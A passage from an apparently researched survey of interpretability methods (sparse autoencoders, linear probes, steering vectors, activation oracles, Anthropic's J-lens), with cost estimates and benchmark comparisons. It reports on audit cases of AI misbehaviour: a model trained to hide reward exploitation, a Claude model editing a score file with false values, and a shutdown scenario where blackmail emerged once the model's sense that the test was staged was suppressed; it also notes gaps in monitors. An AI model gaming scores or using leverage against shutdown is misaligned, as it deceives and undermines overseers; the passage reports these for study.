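One pass through the suite takes 2 to 2.7 H100-hours and costs $6 to $9, plus about $1.50 for labelling. Chanin's study used 84 H100-hours to train 16 SAEs and 500 to 650 to evaluate them, but only because he tested them at 244 stages of training in total. Testing one finished SAE usually takes less time than the 3 to 12 hours he spent training each of his. Testing can still take up most of a small budget when an SAE trains quickly. An SAE that trains in 13 minutes, like those of Brzozowski and Chung, takes about ten times as long to test.

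### Tests that reward the wrong dictionary

A consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations, whose true directions are known. Sparse probing scores rose with true quality. TPP scores, at the usual setting of 10 latents, were unrelated to it. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents switched off instead of 10, better dictionaries tended to score worse. TPP and SCR are also the two tests whose scores often fell during his longest training runs, and he advises against using either.

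The other tests can distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the variants, and four of those only measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a team that compares two similar designs once may just be measuring noise.

He also shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent wrote the wrong direction. Its scores on sparse probing and automated labelling hardly changed, because those tests use only the encoder, but its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with random weights still scored 0.74 on sparse probing, against 0.86 for the real one, so a score of 0.74 means little without the random baseline.

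Most of this evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B and from a synthetic benchmark that Chanin helped create. It is probably good enough for choosing tests. A team that downloads a dictionary can measure the added loss, run the larger version of sparse probing and intervene on a few latents. RAVEL would be a useful addition, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B.

### Very large activations

FVU can be misleading too. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, which an SAE can reconstruct almost perfectly while doing much worse on everything else. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that

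$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

When the main direction holds 99 per cent of the variance ($w = 0.99$), a dictionary that leaves 0.2 per cent of the total unexplained misses 20 per cent of the variance outside it. The paper's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside that direction is about 2.1 times the reported figure. Some other released dictionaries are less affected because their makers rescaled the activations before training.

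The same direction can distort the search for important latents. Researchers often switch off one latent at a time and rank latents by the added loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An SAE can rebuild the main direction from many different sets of latents. Each latent in a set points partly along that direction and partly elsewhere, and the other parts cancel out. Switching off one latent breaks the cancellation and adds a lot of loss, so the latent looks important even though it has no meaning of its own.

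Training on activations with the main direction removed, then adding it back afterwards, raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. A team with a downloaded dictionary can get much the same benefit without retraining by calculating the main direction from a sample of activations, excluding latents that point partly along it from the ranking, and recomputing the FVU without that direction. The problem is smaller in Gemma 2, where 87 to 92 per cent of the top latents recurred anyway. However, the paper's own SAEs were trained on only 5 million tokens of text, so the exact rates may differ for dictionaries with more training.

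### Different latents from different seeds

Even without very large activations, much of what a dictionary learns depends on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP sublayer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent of the latents appeared under different seeds. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

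Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others individually have little effect, and many respond to rare details of spelling or form. As a group, though, these other latents cover much the same space in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides up something real in its own way. The finding about recurring latents is consistent with the odd result for GPT-2, because very large activations mainly disturb the top of the ranking, and across whole dictionaries more important latents were slightly more likely to recur.

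Agreement between seeds may also indicate that a dictionary is correct. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on artificial data and found that the methods with more consistent dictionaries also recovered more of the true directions (a correlation of 0.90). Their own method replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every activation. On real vision and language models, it made dictionaries 17.6 per cent more consistent than the average of six SAE designs, but it needs many more calculations per activation.

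If a team downloads a single dictionary and finds no latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because training with another seed might have produced one. If a conclusion rests on one latent, the team can check whether a second SAE for the same site has a decoder column pointing in nearly the same direction. The second SAE can be one of the extra copies in Gemma Scope 2 or one the team trains itself.

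### AI agents that do the analysis

In automated labelling, a language model guesses a latent's label once. An agent can also write new texts, measure the latent's response and revise the label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that a few rounds of this produce better labels than a single guess. The process takes several calls to the language model per latent, and weaker models may not improve their guesses at all.

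Agents can also search a dictionary for a given concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test texts and submitted one latent for each concept, which the benchmark compared with a latent that experts had picked.

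| | Experts | Best agent on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strength relative to other latents | 100.0 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Telling the concept from similar texts | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering towards the concept | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents came close to the experts at finding latents that respond to the right texts, but the latents they chose steered the model much less well. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 4, the best agent's latents made answers 1.3 points more relevant to the concept, compared with 2.3 points for the experts' latents. Some of the expert latents were public presets for steering, which gave the experts an advantage on this measure. But the agents also often misread their own measurements. The agents' scores broadly followed the general ability of the models running them, so newer models will probably do better.

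Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents can explain circuits, the sets of components responsible for one behaviour, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They asked the agents what each of 163 components did in 84 small transformers with known circuits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right role from five options for 79 per cent of the components, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the purpose of 83 per cent of whole circuits. The agents' written descriptions of single components were worse, scoring no more than 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

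The stronger agents usually began with sensible hypotheses and went wrong when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without an error, compared with 93 per cent for Claude. Claude correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit for adding three numbers in the much larger Llama-3-8B. But success on a published circuit is hard to interpret, because an agent may reproduce the answer from its training data. Khan and colleagues left two tasks out of their benchmark for that reason.

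## Cheaper methods and how dictionaries compare with them

Teams often know what they are looking for before they examine a model. A developer who wants to catch requests for malware can collect examples of such requests instead of searching 131,000 latents for one that responds to them. Linear probes and steering vectors work from such examples. They cost almost nothing, and in most published comparisons they detect or produce a known property at least as well as a dictionary does.

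### Training a linear probe

Suppose a team wants to know whether Gemma 2 9B registers that a user intends harm. It trains a probe in four steps.

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts, and label them 1 and 0.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the activation $x$ at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Find a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ for which the probability below is close to 1 on the harmful prompts and close to 0 on the others.
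4. Test the probe on prompts of a kind that the training set didn't contain.

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\ln p$ over the harmful prompts and $-\ln(1-p)$ over the harmless ones. The direction $w$ has as many entries as the activation, 3,584 in this model, which is often more than the number of examples. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large entries to keep the probe from memorising the training set.

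*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples for each concept to be detected. GPT-4o-mini wrote them for less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost under a cent. Running Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds on an H100, at the speed assumed for SAE training, and costs less than half a cent in GPU rental. Loading the model takes longer, and fitting the probe takes seconds on an ordinary CPU.

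### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector needs the same two sets of examples and no training at all. If $\mu_+$ is the average activation over the texts that show a property and $\mu_-$ the average over the texts that don't, then

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert} \qquad\qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The same direction can also detect the property, since $v \cdot x$ tends to be higher on texts that have it.

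Most of the work goes into choosing the steering strength $\alpha$. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on 10 instructions for each concept, with answers of up to 128 tokens. This comes to at most about 18,000 tokens per concept, which take three minutes to generate at a slow 100 tokens per second and cost 14 to 18 cents. They chose the best strength on half the instructions and measured its effect on the other half. With every steering method they tried, answers followed the user's instruction less well as the strength increased.

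A probe's direction can also serve as a steering vector, but it is often a bad one. For example, activations might have only two entries, where the first is the concept plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the concept. Steering along that direction would also push the second entry down, although it has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along the first entry only, because the noise averages out.

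The choice of texts to average also affects how well a vector works. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 20 patterns of behaviour, such as taking financial risks, on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They averaged activations over either final answers or short texts giving reasons for acting in a certain way. The vectors from reasons changed behaviour more cleanly, while those from final answers often introduced other traits, such as a dismissive tone or a lack of effort.

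Liu and colleagues also found that steering in some early layers seemed to have a large effect only because the model had started to produce gibberish. They counted a range of steering strengths as clean only if fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were impossible to classify, a check that a team can copy for free.

### Five hundred concepts

AxBench is the best-known comparison of these methods with dictionaries. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. They tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each.

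For detection, each method scored passages with and without the concept, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

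| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

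ReFT-r1 is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced. It learns a single direction by training for detection and steering together.

Bad labels account for most of the SAEs' deficit in detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the 144 examples to pick the latent that separated them best, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a team with those examples could train a probe on them and score 0.940. A method that only counts words scored 0.914, which suggests that the concepts were fairly easy to detect from the words in the language model's texts.

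Selecting better latents didn't improve steering with SAEs. The difference of averages had a modest lead over the SAE latent, doing better on 59 per cent of concepts, with ties counted as half. Both were far behind prompting, so asking a model to talk about a topic such as baseball works better than steering it with either method.

### One hundred and thirteen datasets

SAEs might still have an advantage when good examples are scarce. If one latent already represents "living room", a classifier built on it should need few examples, and bad examples should have little effect on it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope.

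Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probe by choosing the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitting a linear classifier to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers applied directly to the activations. For each dataset, they picked the best method on separate validation data, and they checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved the test results. This avoids the bias of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

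With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. They also brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data. When up to half the training labels were wrong, ordinary logistic regression did better than an SAE probe in a direct comparison.

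SAE probes also often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it never became active on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which took each latent's maximum over all tokens instead of reading only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. The share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the baseline a comparable improvement, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

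$$\text{score} = \sum_t s_t\,(x_t \cdot v) \qquad\qquad s_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{t'} e^{x_{t'} \cdot q}}$$

Here $v$ is an ordinary probe direction, and $q$ sets the weight of each token. With this baseline available, the SAE probes won only 8.7 per cent of the time.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built Gemma Scope, so it had reason to want its dictionaries to succeed. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the team's attempt to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. The final test used prompts from other sources, jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

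A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new jailbreaks. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent didn't fit the training set well. A probe on about 20 latents did, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is the information an SAE fails to reconstruct. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the reconstruction error contained information that mattered mainly on new prompts. Harmful intent may also combine too many concepts for any small group of latents to capture, in which case even a much better SAE might perform worse than a probe.

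The team had expected the opposite result. They made basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this project, AxBench, the probing study and similar failures elsewhere.

### Follow-ups from 2026

The steering result has partly changed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the original Gemma Scope dictionaries but replaced the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by subject, and looked for latents that are active on posts with a particular tag and on few other posts. After removing rare tags, as well as latents with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site.

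On several sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute most of this performance to their labels. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, which they say AxBench didn't do, although Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. Most sites took less than 24 hours on one H100 server, and 24 hours would cost $526 to $678 if the server has eight cards. A single gaming card was enough for some sites.

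The result shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that a team will find one for the concept it needs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept whichever pairs of tags and latents matched best, and a team that wants to steer towards a particular concept can't choose that way. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to a model, more useful for research than in a product.

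*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable. It reports that three of four current SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions in artificial data, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. This fits the earlier finding that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents.

None of these comparisons used Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024 on Gemma 2 2B. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained on real conversations, and this kind of training narrowed the gap in Google DeepMind's test but did not close it. The newest suites have probably narrowed the gap, but there is little reason to think they outperform the cheaper methods.

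### What a team loses without a dictionary

A small team loses little by not having a dictionary if it can name the property it cares about and collect examples of it. A probe is cheaper and usually better for detecting the property. Prompting or fine-tuning works better for controlling it than any of the dictionary methods in AxBench, and a difference of averages is the obvious choice if the team has to work on activations. A dictionary's cost is also hard to justify for one property, since a full suite can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a probe costs cents.

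That argument holds only if the team knows what to look for. A probe for harmful intent won't reveal that a model has also learned to flatter its users, but a dictionary might. Smith and colleagues accept this point and think SAEs can still help with puzzling behaviour, though they doubt SAEs will transform the field. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind the 113-dataset study, says a future form of SAE may be more useful. agarriga goes further in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* and calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection.

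McDougall and colleagues, who made Gemma Scope 2, have accordingly become "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about uses such as debugging strange behaviour. They still list finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines as an open problem.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs can also reveal flaws in datasets. In Google DeepMind's harmful-intent project, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, so the team cleaned the data before training any probes. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to SAEs, because they had helped improve the probe that outperformed them.

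Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI writing. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could have found this with an ordinary probe instead of an SAE, since the probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. A dictionary still has the advantage of separating causes that a probe mixes into one direction, and public suites come with labels. A team can also use a dictionary from a different model than the one it is studying, because the fault is in the data.

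Audits are closer to what safety researchers want. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using SAEs, searches of the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, failed. The exercise shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but it did not measure how much they added to the other methods.

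Researchers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did this for GPT-4o, which had begun to misbehave generally after training on narrow sets of bad answers. The researchers ranked SAE latents by how much more active they had become. A latent for a toxic persona stood out, and changing its strength made the bad behaviour stronger or weaker. This may be the best case for dictionaries, because nobody would have known to train a probe for that persona beforehand.

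But simple subtraction can reveal a surprising amount here too. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran both versions of a model on unrelated text and averaged the difference over the first few tokens:

$$\delta = \text{average of } \big(x_{\text{fine-tuned}} - x_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Adding a multiple of $\delta$ to the activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, and this required no dictionary. The trace left by fine-tuning is weaker when developers mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so the method may miss subtler changes.

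A monitor faces the same difficulty when it has to catch kinds of harm that nobody has seen yet. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to detect unsafe prompts using only safe ones as training data. Their simpler method takes four steps:

1. Run the model on safe prompts and encode the activations with an SAE.
2. Group similar prompts into clusters.
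3. Keep only the 1 or 2 per cent of latents that are most often active.
4. Score each new prompt by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, measured on those latents alone.

Prompts that resemble nothing in the safe set get high scores. The dictionary-free alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average safe one, relative to how much safe activations normally vary in that direction:

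$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the safe activations. The table gives AUROC scores for the better of Chen and colleagues' two SAE methods, the Mahalanobis distance, and a linear probe whose training data did include unsafe examples.

| Model | SAE method | Mahalanobis | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
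| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

The SAE method beats the Mahalanobis distance on every model, but on two of them by only 0.003. The probe scores highest throughout, but it used labelled unsafe prompts, which a team facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have. Dictionaries seem to help here, but a team without one could still get most of the same performance from the Mahalanobis distance.

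### Models that describe activations in words

Newer methods use a language model to describe what an activation contains. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The question includes a placeholder token, and a hook inserts the activation at that token's position in one of the first layers. For example, the user could take the activation above "le" in the Space Needle prompt and ask which city the text is about. The oracle learns to answer correctly by training on activations from texts whose content is known. The user can then ask about things that never came up in training, without collecting examples or searching through latents.

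Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025) and tested whether oracles could uncover things that fine-tuned models had learned to conceal, such as a secret word. On all four main tests, their best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use activations. They released their code, along with trained oracles for several open-weight models.

Training an oracle of modest size is cheap. If a team fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter model on a million questions of 100 tokens each, collecting the activations and training take at most about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, or 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in total. At the speed assumed earlier, this takes 4.4 H100-hours and costs $12 to $16, about as much as one small SAE. Failed attempts and preparing the questions would add to the cost.

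In a natural-language autoencoder, one language model turns an activation $x$ into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct $x$ from the description alone. Both are trained to reduce the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, so training doesn't need questions and answers. An SAE also tries to reconstruct activations, but from latents instead of sentences. Training a natural-language autoencoder takes more compute than training an SAE because the first model has to write whole descriptions. That model also has to learn by trial and error which descriptions work, since gradients can't pass through words.

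Both methods produce fluent text whether or not it is true. An oracle might recognise that a text is about Seattle and guess the rest from general knowledge. Even a description that allows accurate reconstruction could contain false statements that the second model has learned to ignore. A team should therefore treat an answer as a hypothesis and test it with a probe or an intervention.

### Probes in deployed systems

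Probes need very little extra compute once a model is in use, because the model computes the activations anyway. A probe on Gemma 2 9B adds about 7,200 FLOPs per token to the model's 18 billion, or one part in 2.5 million. Reading one latent of a JumpReLU SAE takes about the same amount of compute. But reading one latent of a TopK SAE requires running the whole encoder, as Wu and colleagues point out, because the SAE has to compare all its latents. With 131,072 latents, that adds about 5 per cent to the compute needed to run the model.

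Cheap monitoring still produces false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. It flags about 1,095 prompts, of which about 1,000 are harmless. Blocking them all would annoy many users, but a slower, more accurate classifier can check them at little cost because they make up only about 0.1 per cent of the traffic.

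Anthropic uses this kind of arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens all conversations with classifiers that need little computing, including linear probes, and passes suspicious conversations to stronger classifiers. It used 40 times less computing than the baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Google DeepMind has also put probes that detect misuse into public versions of Gemini. Its *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, so a team should test on conversations as long as those its users have.

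A small developer can do the same with an open-weight model by running its probes through vLLM-Lens. Probes and steering vectors pass the commodity test more easily than methods that require a dictionary, because the model's weights are all a team needs from others.

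## Very large and closed models

Some frontier models are so large that they fill whole servers, which makes every experiment more expensive than it would be on a small model. Others are closed, so outsiders can't experiment on their internals unless the developer agrees.

### DeepSeek R1

In 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It trained one on general reasoning text and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public dictionaries for any model of that size.

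Few outsiders can run R1 itself. At 8 bits, its weights take up slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight 80-gigabyte cards, so it needs two such servers, which cost $44 to $56 an hour at the rental prices used earlier. Goodfire's download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, therefore includes databases of the texts that activate each latent most strongly. A researcher with a laptop can use these to work out what a latent responds to, but has to rent the servers to steer R1 with it.

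In Goodfire's experiments, steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed. Steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 per cent of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", so Goodfire suspects that the model processes this opening as if it were part of the prompt. Its evidence is that tokens with unusually large activations, which normally appear at the very start of a response, also appear near the end of this opening in R1.

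The other oddity appeared at high steering strengths. An ordinary model steered too hard towards dogs writes only about dogs, then produces gibberish. With some latents, R1 instead returned to its normal answer before becoming incoherent at still higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that training on long reasoning teaches a model to recover from such disturbances. This is a guess, since the company had not studied either effect systematically, but it would matter for safety if a model could undo an edit meant to suppress dishonest answers.

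### A trillion parameters overnight

Goodfire has since trained an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company collected 3 billion activations in one night using a modified version of SGLang, an open inference engine similar to vLLM.

1. The engine reads finished texts instead of generating new ones. It can then process many tokens of a text at once, which is much faster.
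2. It copies the residual stream just after the MLP's output has joined it. At that point, each of the eight GPUs that share the model already holds the complete sum, so nothing has to gather the pieces.
3. Each copy goes into a reserved part of the GPU's memory, and a separate thread moves it to ordinary memory while the model continues.
4. Another thread sorts the mixed tokens back into their original documents, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

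Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten servers finished in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken nearly a week.

It doesn't give a price or name its GPUs. The next table assumes H100s, a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and the storage price used for Gemma Scope, $20 per terabyte per month. The training estimate uses the earlier formula and Kimi K2's activation length of 7,168.

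| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 3 billion activations | 476 GPU-hours | $1,300–1,700 |
| Storing them for a month | 33 terabytes | $660 |
| Training the dictionary | 23 GPU-hours | $64–83 |

The total is $2,000 to $2,400, about what a small team might spend on a workstation. Engineers' time would cost far more, because somebody has to modify the engine and find the mistakes. Goodfire's post doesn't mention releasing the modified engine or the dictionary. A team starting today could avoid some of this work by using vLLM-Lens, which records the residual stream in a fast engine.

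Goodfire also used the dictionary to steer the model's reasoning while it wrote code, and could turn latents up or down partway through. The post shows examples but doesn't measure how reliably this works.

Probes cost even less. The run with three lie detectors on Kimi K2.5 cost $3 to $4. A small team can therefore afford to test an open model of this size for a known property or examine a single layer.

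### What mixture-of-experts designs change

The bill for Kimi K2 is low partly because the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. In nearly every layer, it has 384 small networks, called experts, where an ordinary transformer has one MLP. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert works on every token. AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025) reports that 32 billion of the trillion parameters are active at a time. So in the earlier formulas, memory depends on the total number of parameters, and computation depends on the number of active ones. A token takes only 3.6 times as much arithmetic on Kimi K2 as on Gemma 2 9B, although Kimi K2 is about 110 times as large. If it used all its weights for every token, it would need 31 times as much arithmetic as it does. Some of this advantage is lost in practice, because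 Goodfire's speed works out to about 110 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU, a little over a quarter of the speed assumed for smaller models.

Probes, steering vectors and residual-stream dictionaries need no changes for these mixture-of-experts models, because all the experts add to the same stream. Methods that examine the MLP are harder to adapt. Each expert, except the one that is always on, processes on average one token in 48, so Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would give it only about 62 million activations. A transcoder for the whole sublayer has to imitate the router's choices as well as the experts. This is possible at smaller sizes, since a cross-layer transcoder exists for GPT-OSS 20B, which has the same kind of design.

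Researchers studying a mixture-of-experts model have to decide which parts of it to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses the individual expert as its unit of analysis, while *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does not limit its analysis to single experts.

### The first dictionaries for closed models

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4, also a closed model. The paper reports diminishing returns, with ten times as much computing removing only about 18 per cent of the error that more computing could remove.

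The 2025 conference version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* explains that OpenAI released its training code, a full suite of autoencoders for the much smaller GPT-2, and a website for viewing the GPT-4 latents. Outsiders could see examples of what a GPT-4 latent responded to, but they couldn't test it on a new prompt because they had no access to GPT-4's activations.

### How Anthropic reads Claude's activations now

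Anthropic's main recent paper on its own models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), uses a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no dictionary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens uses this idea to find, for every word in Claude's vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any layer and token. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the collection of patterns the J-space.

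In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to pick a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the J-lens list. They then replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for rugby:

$$x' = x - a\,v_{\text{soccer}} + a\,v_{\text{rugby}}$$

Here $v$ is the pattern for each word and $a$ is its strength. Claude answered "rugby", so the pattern influenced the answer rather than just reflecting a choice made elsewhere in the model.

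The same kind of swap changed intermediate steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" is active partway through the model although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that these answers all draw on a shared representation.

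The J-space makes up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents at every token, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost completely failed.

A monitor based on the J-lens may miss harmful behaviour that has become as automatic as continuing a text, because that behaviour might leave little trace in the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish.

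Anthropic already uses the J-lens to check its models. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. The pattern for "realistic" was active over the sentence in which it decided on the edit, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active while it typed the false values.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and came across material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it began writing. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the original test may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged, and researchers could not have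 discovered this from its answers alone.

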